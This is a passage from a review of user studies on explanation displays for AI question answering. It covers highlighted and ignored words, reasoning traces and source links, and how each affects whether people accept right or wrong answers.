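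Records of what users did next would help only partly. A click on "Must include" shows that someone noticed the label and wanted the word back, but not whether the new results were better or whether other people were right to ignore the label. To find out whether the marks helped people judge when to trust an answer, researchers would have to know which answers were right and compare the decisions of people who did and did not see the marks.

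Some people also misread the marks. In *doing Google searches getting response : missing*, a thread on the repair site iFixit's public help forum, someone who had seen struck-through words asked "are my searches censored?" Other users explained that the words were not in the result, but one commenter insisted that a hacker was responsible and that their laptop was being monitored. In a second iFixit thread, *after google searches why strike through text*, a commenter with the same username asked whether their phone or computer had been hacked or someone had censored the word. These anecdotes come from very few people and don't show how common the misreading is. The mistake is understandable, because a line through a word in ordinary writing means somebody has deleted it.

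Underlines can also confuse users. In another anecdote, jpriemer asked on a Power BI forum what the dashed and double red underlines in a related editor meant (*Smart Narrative Errors (red underline)*). In a more systematic study, *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations*, Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people and interviewed 11. They concluded that searchers have a relatively unsophisticated understanding of how search engines choose and rank results. If so, many users have little knowledge to help them work out what an unfamiliar mark means.

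Users can also believe that a system has dropped a word when it hasn't. Tory and Setlur (2019), in *Do What I Mean, Not What I Say!*, ran a study with 41 volunteers before Tableau built Ask Data. The volunteers typed questions about the passengers on the *Titanic*, and a hidden human operator produced the charts. One participant with a chart of survival rates by age asked for the number of survivors as well. The new chart still included age but showed it by colour instead of along an axis, and the participant exclaimed, "age has disappeared!" A display that marked "age" as used might have prevented this mistake.

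The study did not test greyed-out words, and all the volunteers had experience with spreadsheets and Tableau. It compared versions of the system that differed in how much they inferred about what the user meant and how much they carried over from earlier questions. The most basic version did surprisingly well because people could predict what it would do. The most frustrating version carried things over by fixed rules without inferring what the user wanted, and participants could not tell what it would keep. Marking dropped words might reduce that sort of frustration without improving anyone's decisions.

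Tory and Setlur also explain why it is hard to measure the decisions people make with a tool like this. If researchers set a precise task with a known answer, the wording of the task influences what participants type. If participants ask whatever they like, there may be no correct answer to compare with the system's. An experiment on marked words can avoid this problem by giving participants a finished question and an answer to judge, but they must then work out what someone else meant before they can tell whether a dropped word matters.

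## How people read highlighted and unhighlighted words

Users can misread a display even when every score in it is correct. The people who thought struck-out search terms had been censored are an extreme case. Researchers have also measured smaller misreadings of ordinary heatmaps, in which a stronger colour means a higher score.

### What changes a word's apparent importance

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from customer reviews. Red backgrounds of varying strength supposedly showed how much each word had mattered to an AI model that judged whether the review was positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

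The researchers coloured the words using random scores, which covered every strength of colour evenly and broke the usual link between a word's meaning and its score. If people had read only the colour, no other property of a word should have affected their ratings. The researchers tested this with a statistical model that estimated the effect of each property after allowing for the word's colour and each person's tendency to rate high or low.

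Colour had by far the largest effect, so participants broadly understood the display. But several irrelevant properties also shifted the ratings. The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who saw random scores for a supposed fact-checking model, and with 60 people who saw real integrated gradients scores for English reviews. The table lists which properties had a statistically significant effect in each study.

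| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How late the sentence came in the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative feeling of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
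| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

With this many tests, some of the effects that appeared only once could be chance. The effect of word length is the safest finding because it appeared in all three studies. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have larger coloured boxes, and then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also rose gradually during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence.

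Participants rated the same shade as less important when other words in the sentence were darker. This effect of rank is a particular problem for ignored words, because a user who sees a pale word cannot tell whether it had almost no effect or just less than a darker word. Mudrakarta and colleagues' display would add to the problem, because it scaled each colour to the strongest word in the question.

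Participants also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words than their colour justified. Schuff and colleagues think people were partly answering the easier question of which words they would have found important themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they weren't sure why a full stop would matter. This is a problem for the 2018 proposal. The ignored words that should worry a user are the ones that seem important, such as "symmetrical" or "not", and users may assume the system used those words even when their colour indicates otherwise.

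### Corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. One changes the colours to cancel the misreading that their statistical model predicts. For each word, the predicted error is

b = u(s, x) − u(s₀, x₀)

Here s₀ is the word's original score, s is the score used to colour it, and x is its properties, such as length. The function u predicts how important people will think the word is, and x₀ is a neutral set of properties for comparison. If b is positive, people will probably overrate the word, so the procedure makes it slightly paler, and if b is negative, it makes the word slightly darker. The procedure goes through the sentence repeatedly because changing one word's colour changes the rank of the others.

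The correction worked well in the statistical model's predictions. For "I remain unhappy", it removed 84% of the predicted error. But the same model was used to design the correction, so a real test had to measure how people responded.

The other remedy was a bar chart, which gives each word's bar the same amount of space regardless of the word's length. The 60 people in the integrated gradients study rated 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars. The bars eliminated the effect of word length, but the corrected colours replaced it with a different distortion that the researchers considered equally bad.

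With the corrected colours, ratings stayed level through the session. However, ratings with the ordinary colours showed no statistically significant change over the session in that study either, so there may have been little to correct. Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies, including the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected the bars to reduce.

Another drawback of colour correction is that it can tint a word with a score of zero if the model predicts that people will underrate that word. Some participants seemed to treat a very pale colour and no colour as different in kind, even though the scores might hardly differ. One gave a symbol the lowest rating because it had "no color code around it at all". Correction could therefore remove the sign that a word had no effect. A bar chart would avoid this, since a score of zero leaves an empty space.

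### The influence of neighbouring words

Scores are also assigned word by word, but people read in phrases. A reader who sees "New York" may find it hard to treat the two words as separate pieces of evidence. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores.

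A neighbouring word could raise or lower a word's rating. When the scores were random, a word's rating moved towards the score of the word to its left if both belonged to the same common phrase. For example, if "New" was dark, people rated a moderately coloured "York" as more important than its own colour implied. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark one made the word seem less important.

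With SHAP scores, the clear effect came instead from the word to the right within a phrase. Ratings moved towards that word's score when the rated word was pale and away from it when the rated word had a medium colour. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this happens because SHAP scores for nearby words depend on each other. They describe their study only as proof that such effects exist. That seems right, since a designer could not use these results to predict how a particular phrase will look to a user.

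The study also confirmed that word length, grammatical role and the order of the sentences affect ratings. The paper reports the same for capital letters, but in its own figures that effect is significant only with random scores.

The direction of the shift matters for ignored words. If "not" is pale and "allow" is dark in "hotels that do not allow dogs", a shift towards "allow" would make "not" look used, while a shift away would make it more obvious that the system ignored it. With random scores, the shift towards the neighbouring word appeared only for moderately coloured words, so a word with no colour might not be affected. But with SHAP scores it appeared for pale words, which are the ones a user would need to notice.

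### Noticing what is absent

A display that colours only the used words leaves users to work out which words the system ignored. People can do this when someone points to the word. In Schuff and colleagues' first study, one participant saw a pale or uncoloured surname in a review and wrote, "It probably didn't even notice the last name". The 2018 proposal relies on this inference, but here it was false because the scores were random and no model had processed the sentence.

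But the researchers had asked about that word, whereas an ordinary user has to notice the missing colour without help. Psychologists have found that people are often worse at learning from something absent than from something present. They call this the feature-positive effect and first found it in pigeons. A pigeon learns quickly when pecking brings food only if an extra symbol appears, but more slowly when pecking brings food only if that symbol is missing.

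*Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes how Newman and colleagues established the effect in people in 1980. They showed participants cards with four symbols each, asked them to guess whether each card was "good", and told them after every guess whether they were right. Some participants had to discover that a card was good if it had a triangle, which took them an average of 17.8 trials. Others had to discover that a card was good if it had no triangle, which took an average of 62.9.

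The same difference appeared when the feature was a relation between symbols. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) used cards on which some letters matched. People learned faster when the match marked the correct cards than when it marked the incorrect ones.

The size of the effect varies. Richardson and Massel (1982) gave the same people both kinds of rule and found a smaller gap. People needed 39 trials for a rule about a present letter and 59 for one about an absent letter. The gap disappeared if people first learned a rule about a letter's presence and then one about the same letter's absence. This suggests that users who have learned what a coloured word means might find it easier to learn what an uncoloured one means.

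Rassin also gave 82 students ten puzzles in which they had to work out which symbol predicted that a cat would appear. They solved an average of 2.9 of the five puzzles where the symbol's presence was the clue, and 2.5 of the five where its absence was. Only 40% of the students did better with presence, while 40% showed no difference and 20% did better with absence. Each puzzle had all its examples on one page, with no time limit, so students could compare them directly. That may be why the effect was much weaker than with Newman's cards.

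A simple warning can help too. Rassin (2014), in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, reduced the effect by telling participants that the solution might lie in something being absent. A sentence above a heatmap explaining that uncoloured words had little influence might therefore provide some of the benefit of marking those words explicitly.

### Missing information in consumer choices

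Consumer researchers study a related problem called omission neglect. Wright, Clarkson and Kardes (2015) explain in *The Effects of Omitting-Then-Revealing Product Attribute Information* that people often rely on the information in front of them and neglect important missing information, which can lead to biased judgements that are hard to change. For example, someone might feel sure about a camera after reading about its lens and screen without noticing that the description leaves out battery life. People are especially prone to this when they judge one product alone instead of comparing several, and a user of a question-answering system normally sees one answer at a time.

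A user could notice that "symmetrical" is grey and not realise that this casts doubt on the answer. Consumers can make a similar mistake. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes a series of experiments on how people react when marketers withhold information relevant to a decision. Participants were much too forgiving of the omissions, and even people who notice that a seller has withheld something may not ask themselves why.

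Omission neglect also depends on the situation. In the studies reported in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, people were more likely to notice missing information without prompting when a judgement concerned the near rather than the distant future, or when they were thinking concretely rather than abstractly. Someone looking for a dog-free hotel for tonight has a near and concrete problem, so they may be more alert to missing information than someone casually comparing cameras.

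This research seems to apply best to displays that leave out the ignored word, such as a restated question that drops "in France" or a reasoning summary that omits "not". It seems to apply less well to heatmaps, which still show the ignored word but without colour.

### The case for marking ignored words

If people learn more easily from a mark than from the absence of one, a display should mark each ignored word, for example with a line through it. Research on visual search supports this. People can find a circle with a line through it equally quickly however many plain circles surround it, but they take longer to find a plain circle among circles with lines as the number of circles grows. Finding a struck-through word in an otherwise plain question resembles the easy search, while finding an uncoloured word among coloured ones is closer to the hard one.

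None of these experiments on absence used AI explanations, so their results may not apply to a question-answering system. Newman's participants had to remember that the triangle missing from one card had appeared on others. Rassin mentions this demand on memory as one possible explanation of the effect, though nobody had tested it. If it is correct, the effect should be weaker for grey words, because they remain on the screen. Newman's participants also had to discover a rule, whereas a designer can tell users what grey means.

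Three studies with abstract problems provide some evidence on the other side. The problems included features whose absence implied another feature, as when something that is not red must be another colour, but people still relied mainly on the features that were present. They did better with features whose absence was informative when the problem also stated how often each feature was absent. By analogy, showing ignored words in grey may not be enough unless the display also explains what grey means.

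A direct test would give two groups the same questions, answers and scores. One group would see colours on the words the system used, and the other marks on the words it ignored. Researchers could then ask both groups what the system had missed, without pointing to any particular word.

### When a harmless omission looks like a mistake

A line through a word draws attention whether or not the word mattered. It also looks like a correction, so users may assume something has gone wrong even when the system was right to ignore the word. This would probably do little harm with "please", which most people can see is unnecessary. It would be worse with words that look important but were redundant in that case.

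For example, the system in Basaj and colleagues' deletion test needed only the word "type" to answer the Grand Canyon question correctly. A display that struck out the words it did not need would show "~~What~~ type ~~of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?~~" above the correct answer. Few people would trust that answer, because the marks don't show that the passage had made the other words redundant.

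If users react to every mark in the same way, they will not get better at telling which answers to trust. Grey marks are less alarming, but users are also more likely to miss them. Making the marks easier to notice will therefore also make users more alarmed by those on words that the system could safely ignore.

When a system marks ignored words, users also have to interpret answers that have no marks. If marks are more common on wrong answers, an unmarked answer is more likely to be right, and users should be more willing to accept it. But the feature-positive effect suggests that people will find it harder to learn from the absence of a mark than to learn to distrust a marked answer.

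## Experiments with highlighted words in question answering

One experiment came close to testing the 2018 proposal on users. People played a trivia game with a computer teammate, and the screen highlighted the words in each question that the computer had matched to its evidence. The computer had not used the unhighlighted words in the match.

### A trivia game with a computer teammate

*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) uses a game called Quizbowl. Each question is a series of clues that appears one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt at any point to answer. They earn ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one.

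The computer searched Wikipedia and old Quizbowl questions for the text that best matched the clues so far, and suggested the answer attached to that text. Besides the highlights, players could see the computer's ten best guesses with their scores, and extracts from the matching texts, which the researchers called evidence.

The clues in one question about the Congo River included a central basin known as "the cuvette" and a navigable stretch that begins at Kisangani. The evidence extracts mention Kisangani but not the cuvette, so the researchers' rule would leave "cuvette" unhighlighted. This omission is harmless because Kisangani is enough to identify the river. Quizbowl questions give several clues to the same answer, so an unhighlighted word usually matters less than an ignored "not" in a hotel request.

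The researchers recruited 40 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 40 novices from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. After excluding players who answered very few questions, they analysed 30 experts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices, who answered 600. For each question, the software randomly chose which of the three aids a player saw, if any. Experts competed against each other, while novices played alone.

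Highlights improved experts' accuracy more than any other single aid, while evidence helped novices most. Both groups answered earliest with highlights. Seeing highlights and evidence together helped experts further but not novices, perhaps because novices had too much to read while the question was still appearing.

Without aids, novices waited much longer than experts before answering. With aids, novices answered at about the same point as experts, but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and were worse than experts at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones.

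Inaccurate highlights cannot explain this result. The system was linear, so the words that matched could be read directly from its calculation, without the approximations that neural networks require. Impatience may explain some of it. Novices had no opponents who could answer first while they waited for more clues. But most stopped as soon as they had answered the required 20 questions, so they may have wanted to finish quickly.

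The proposal's users usually don't know the answer, so they resemble the novices more than the experts. An expert can compare the highlighted clues the computer matched with what they already know, but a novice may not be able to tell whether those clues are enough.

Even experts sometimes rejected a correct suggestion. When a question asked who wrote a book with a preface titled "Ad Lectorem", the computer guessed Copernicus. Its evidence was a sentence saying that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers. The researchers suspect that the "not" confused them, although the question asked who wrote the book, not the preface.

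The experiment could not show whether players paid attention to the unhighlighted words, because nobody tracked their eyes or asked them what the computer had missed. Bansal and colleagues also note that the paper does not report how accurate the computer was on these questions. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether players would have done better by always accepting its first guess.

### Highlights that the model chooses

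Language models can also highlight their own answers. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to copy out the question with tags around the key facts. The model then writes a step-by-step answer with matching tags where it uses those facts, and the interface turns the tags into coloured highlights.

The model learns what to tag from examples. In the first 15, the researchers tagged a phrase if the question would be unanswerable without it, a rule much like a deletion test. But the tags on a new answer are only the model's own account of which facts are important, not attribution scores or the result of a deletion test on that answer.

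The researchers asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with up to two minutes per answer. The questions came from a set of arithmetic problems and a set of reading exercises, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the text with highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that students accepted | 84.48% | 78.82% |
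| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.83% | 72.21% |
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |

Highlights made students about a quarter faster and more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without, so the highlights increased overreliance. Calculated from the average acceptance rates, response bias (c) moved from −0.1 to −0.4, toward accepting answers. Discrimination (d′) fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, so students also seem to have become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

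Accuracy varied widely between students, and the paper gives spreads of 20 to 30 percentage points around each figure. If these are standard deviations between students and the two groups were about the same size, the harm on wrong answers is better established than the benefit on right answers, because the first difference is about 2.6 times its standard error and the second is only 0.9 times.

The scoring may exaggerate both differences. When students ran out of time, the researchers recorded a rejection. The group without highlights was slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would make it look better at rejecting wrong answers and worse at accepting right ones.

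One of the wrong answers students accepted was about an American football match in which a kicker scored three field goals in the last quarter. The model highlighted the first two in the passage but not the third, and answered "two". The third was still visible, but the students who accepted the answer either missed it or didn't see that it mattered. The research on noticing absent features would predict this sort of mistake.

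Other mistakes had nothing to do with ignored words. In an answer about a fog bank, the model used the right facts but gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Even an accurate display of ignored words would not have revealed this error.

### When accepting more answers pays off

Half of the answers in the students' pool were wrong, but many models are right much more often. When most answers are right, a display that makes people accept more of them can improve their decisions overall, even if it makes them worse at catching errors.

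Let m be the share of answers that the model gets right. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, highlights raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points on right answers and lowered it by 17.38 points on wrong ones. They therefore improve overall accuracy only if

5.66m > 17.38(1 − m)

which means that m must be greater than 17.38 / 23.04, or about 75%. The next table applies the students' rates to models of different accuracy.

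| Answers the model gets right | Correct decisions without highlights | Correct decisions with highlights | Wrong answers accepted per 100, without | Wrong answers accepted per 100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 13.9 | 22.6 |
| 60% | 76.2% | 72.6% | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 97% | 78.6% | 83.6% | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The 2018 photograph system was right 61% of the time, so highlights with this effect would have made its users' decisions worse. With a model that is right 90% of the time, users would make about three more correct decisions per 100 but would also accept 63% more wrong answers.

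Overall accuracy hides this cost because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone who rejects a correct answer about a medicine may lose a few minutes checking it, while someone who accepts a wrong one may be harmed. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, highlights are worthwhile only if

m > 17.38k / (17.38k + 5.66)

For k = 3, the model has to be right more than 90% of the time, and for k = 10, about 97%. These figures assume that people's habits stay the same as the model improves. But people who rarely see an error may check less carefully, so rates measured in an experiment with many errors may not apply to a more accurate model.

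Nguyen and colleagues similarly estimated an average gain of 3.33 points with highlights across 17 sets of test questions. The estimate fell for all five models on a set of questions about spatial relations, where the models were right between 47% and 72% of the time. However, part of the estimated gain came from the models, because the prompt that produced the highlights also tended to make their answers more accurate.

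The prompt raised the accuracy of four models by an average of about eight points on the altered puzzles from Jang and colleagues' study. A model that has to tag the key facts seems less likely to override them. Users benefit from the higher accuracy even if they never look at the highlights.

The prompt would have to cut the model's errors by about 38% to offset the students' greater willingness to accept wrong answers. On a set of algebra problems, it cut one Gemini model's error rate by much more than that, from 18.6% to 3.9%. On a set of reading questions, it cut the same model's error rate only from 16.4% to 13.8%, so users would probably have accepted more wrong answers than before. A product could also use the tags to improve the answer and then hide them from the user.

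The same arithmetic helps explain some encouraging results from earlier studies. Bansal and colleagues reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions and found that the system alone was usually more accurate than people using it. In a study of fake hotel reviews that used highlighted words, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the system 74.6%, and the system alone 87.0%, so anything that made people accept more of the system's predictions would have looked helpful.

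To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues matched their system's accuracy to the participants'. In a pilot study, they asked 50 people in each of three groups to judge the sentiment of 50 beer reviews. One group saw only the system's prediction and confidence. The second also saw highlights on words that supported the prediction, and the third saw those highlights plus words for the opposite verdict in a second colour.

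Neither kind of highlighting significantly changed overall accuracy. With one colour, people did slightly better when the system was right and worse when it was wrong. The second colour weakened this effect, probably because it drew attention to reasons for doubt. If a review began with praise and ended with complaints, someone who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading before reaching the complaints.

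This suggests that marking reasons for doubt can reduce overreliance, which is encouraging for the 2018 proposal. But people were more accurate overall with one colour than with two, and the second colour marked words that counted against the prediction, not words the system had ignored.

### Evidence helps more than highlights

People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in an experiment that gave them new information. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), González, Bansal and colleagues used questions people had typed into Google and a system that found answers in Wikipedia. They chose the questions so that the system was right half the time. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting an answer.

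Each of the seven versions of the display had 75 participants. Some heard the answers through a simulated voice assistant, and others read them on a screen. When participants heard only the answer, they made the correct decision 57.2% of the time. The table shows the results when they also got the system's confidence, with or without the text the answer came from.

| What participants got with the answer | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
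|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 68.1% | 40% |
| Confidence and one sentence of evidence, spoken | 75.6% | 34% |
| Confidence and one sentence of evidence, on screen | 74.7% | 32% |
| Confidence and a longer passage, on screen | 77.6% | 30% |

Because half of the answers were right, the figures also imply that people accepted roughly 85% of right answers with the spoken sentence, compared with 76% with confidence alone. People therefore accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.5. Hearing the longer passage helped much less, with 70.4% correct decisions, and nearly two-thirds of the people who heard it found it too long.

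González and colleagues suggest that evidence worked because it gave people new information. Highlights in a review only point to words the reader can already see. This explanation seems plausible, and it is a problem for the 2018 proposal, because users already know which words they typed. However, they don't know that the system ignored one of them, so marking that word would add some information.

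The experiment may overstate how much the evidence helps people in ordinary use. The researchers removed questions where the system's answer was right but the evidence did not support it. With a real system, some correct answers would come with poor evidence, and people might reject them.

Among participants who read the longer passage and gave useful feedback, 40% said that highlighting key items would make the task easier and faster. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *What Else Do I Need to Know?* They used questions that required facts from two Wikipedia articles, but gave the system only one of the articles. In their example, a user asks which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*, and the system answers "Alicia Vikander". The article about the film does not mention that Vikander is Swedish, so a user who doesn't already know this cannot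 tell that the answer is wrong.

The researchers analysed responses from 95 people, who each judged seven right answers and three wrong ones. Those who saw only the article about the answer agreed with 61% of the wrong answers, while those who also saw the second article agreed with 47%. Highlighting the important sentences in both articles made almost no difference (46%). Agreement with right answers was 89% without the second article and 88% with it.

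These highlights were better than most real systems could provide because they came from the dataset's own list of the sentences needed to answer each question. Yet people who made a wrong judgement were about as confident with highlights as without them. Each group had only about 24 people, who each saw three wrong answers, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In a fourth group, the second article was sometimes about a related topic but didn't help answer the question. Participants accepted 74% of the right answers when the article was unhelpful, compared with 93% when it was useful. If irrelevant background can make people doubt right answers, marking words that the system ignored without harming its answer might do the same.

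### When people prefer the less useful highlights

None of the experiments above used integrated gradients, the method behind the 2018 proposal. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) used it in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, but they highlighted words in the source passage instead of the question. They also tested conservative LRP, another attribution method, and highlights made by people.

To get the human highlights, the researchers asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and either mark the text that explained their answer or explain it in writing. The words marked by the two machine methods overlapped with those people chose by only about 16% to 24%. The machine highlights were also more scattered, so the researchers displayed only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people usually marked.

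This made the display easier to read, but the system had not necessarily ignored every unhighlighted word. The word with the 16th-highest score would look the same as a word with a score of zero, even if it had contributed almost as much as the last highlighted word.

Another 136 people judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. Each person saw one of nine versions of the display, including written explanations, a highlight on the answer alone and two versions with no explanation. Everyone was told that the answers and explanations came from AI, even when people had written them.

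Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but there were no significant differences in how well they judged the answers. Integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who used it had the highest scores. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse.

One reason is that the AI was wrong half the time, so people who distrusted it were often right. Some groups also had as few as 15 people, so the high score for integrated gradients could be due to chance. The score is not good evidence that confusing highlights help people, but it is another reason not to choose a display by its ratings alone.

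Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge highlights against their own idea of what is relevant. In one example, the question was what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. The system answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the display highlighted "posthumously declared" just before those words in the passage. The correct answer, "Khagan", appeared earlier in the same sentence. Someone who checked only whether the highlights looked relevant would have found the question's own word, "posthumously", highlighted beside the wrong answer.

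### Mistakes that marks on ignored words might catch

The reports of these experiments don't describe a display that marked ignored words separately from used ones, but some of their examples of wrong answers suggest when such a display could help.

González and colleagues attributed 60% to 65% of their participants' mistakes to evidence that sounded plausible but did not answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua. Its evidence was a sentence that gave his birth name, nationality and religious order but did not mention adoptive parents. A display that marked question words with no match in the evidence would have marked "adoptive parents".

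The same test would fail for another 30% to 35% of the mistakes, which came from words that the question and the evidence shared. Asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered "30". Its evidence began "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", but according to the rest of the passage, this total included the American League and each league had 15. "Teams" and "National League" both had matches in the evidence, so the display would have left them unmarked and might have made the answer look safer.

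A mark could also show the user what to check. If the system ignored "non-Swedish" in the question about *The Light Between Oceans*, a mark on that word would give the user a reason to look up Vikander's nationality. The user still couldn't tell from the mark whether the answer was wrong, because a system that ignored the word could have named someone who was not Swedish anyway.

But people may notice that something is missing and still accept the answer. One participant in Goyal and colleagues' study realised that some questions were about two games while the article covered only one. The participant chose "certain" anyway, explaining that "most of the time, AI made the right prediction".

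## Experiments with reasoning, sources and uncertainty shown beside answers

Chat systems don't mark the words they ignored, but many show other information beside an answer, such as a summary of the model's reasoning or a list of sources. Researchers have tested how these displays affect people's decisions, and some counted how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Nobody has published such counts for marks on ignored words, so these experiments are the best guide to how much a display can help someone who doesn't know the answer.

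### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. They gave each participant eight problems from a notoriously hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, on top of a fixed payment.

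The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, while each of the others also saw R1's raw reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments. In the table, d′ is the measure of discrimination used earlier, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

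| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. People who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. If the traces had only persuaded people, acceptance of both should have risen. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less than the two-sided arguments did. Even the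 one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones.

The paper also claims that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. The researchers attributed the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they recruited all five groups in the same way, so this does not explain why the groups with explanations had lower figures.

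The two-sided arguments may still be the best of the five at preventing overreliance, since the group that saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap of 7 percentage points between this group and the one that saw only the answer amounts to about seven judgements. That is roughly one standard error, which could easily be chance. The effect of traces on right answers is about 2.2 standard errors. This is better evidence but still not strong, because the researchers tested four displays and each person made several judgements. The experiment is some evidence that traces helped, but not enough to rank them against two-sided arguments.

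Explanations seem to have helped people only when they did not already know the answer. When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer alone, 51.2% with one-sided explanations, 56.7% with two-sided arguments, 57.0% with summaries and 58.9% with traces. When they thought they might solve it given time, they judged 47.4% correctly with the answer alone, 51.8% with summaries and between 61% and 64% with the other three displays. When they said they already knew the answer, those who saw no explanation did best, at 80.0%. These subgroups are smaller still, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is encouraging for users who ask a question because they don't know the answer.

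A trace could help people who cannot solve the problem themselves, even though traces often leave out what influenced the answer, possibly because a confused trace warns them that the answer may be wrong. The paper's figures imply that about 56% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, compared with about 45% when they found it helpful. Their impression of the trace was therefore only a weak guide to whether the answer was right. But they relied on it far too heavily, accepting 87% of answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others.

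Users of the main commercial systems would be closest to the group that read summaries, where the improvement was small. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, wrote those summaries, and current ones may be better or worse at preserving the signs of a mistake.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations, which give readers reasons to believe an answer, with sources, which readers can use to check it. They gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. The researchers had prepared its answers in advance, mostly with GPT-4o, so that they could add or remove an explanation and three links to sources.

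| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. The researchers had based the questions on surprising facts from children's books and kept only the questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. People would probably do better with ordinary questions.

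The explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. The one-sided explanation in Palod and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, raising acceptance by 13.6 and 3.8 points. Because the two experiments used different questions and models, their similar results are stronger evidence together than either is alone. In both, an argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong, but somewhat more so when it was right.

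As with the highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, whether that is a good trade depends on how often the system is right and how harmful its errors are. If Kim and colleagues' figures held for a system that was right 90% of the time, explanations would lead people to accept about ten more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones for every 100 answers. This would be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong answer was more than about 21 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

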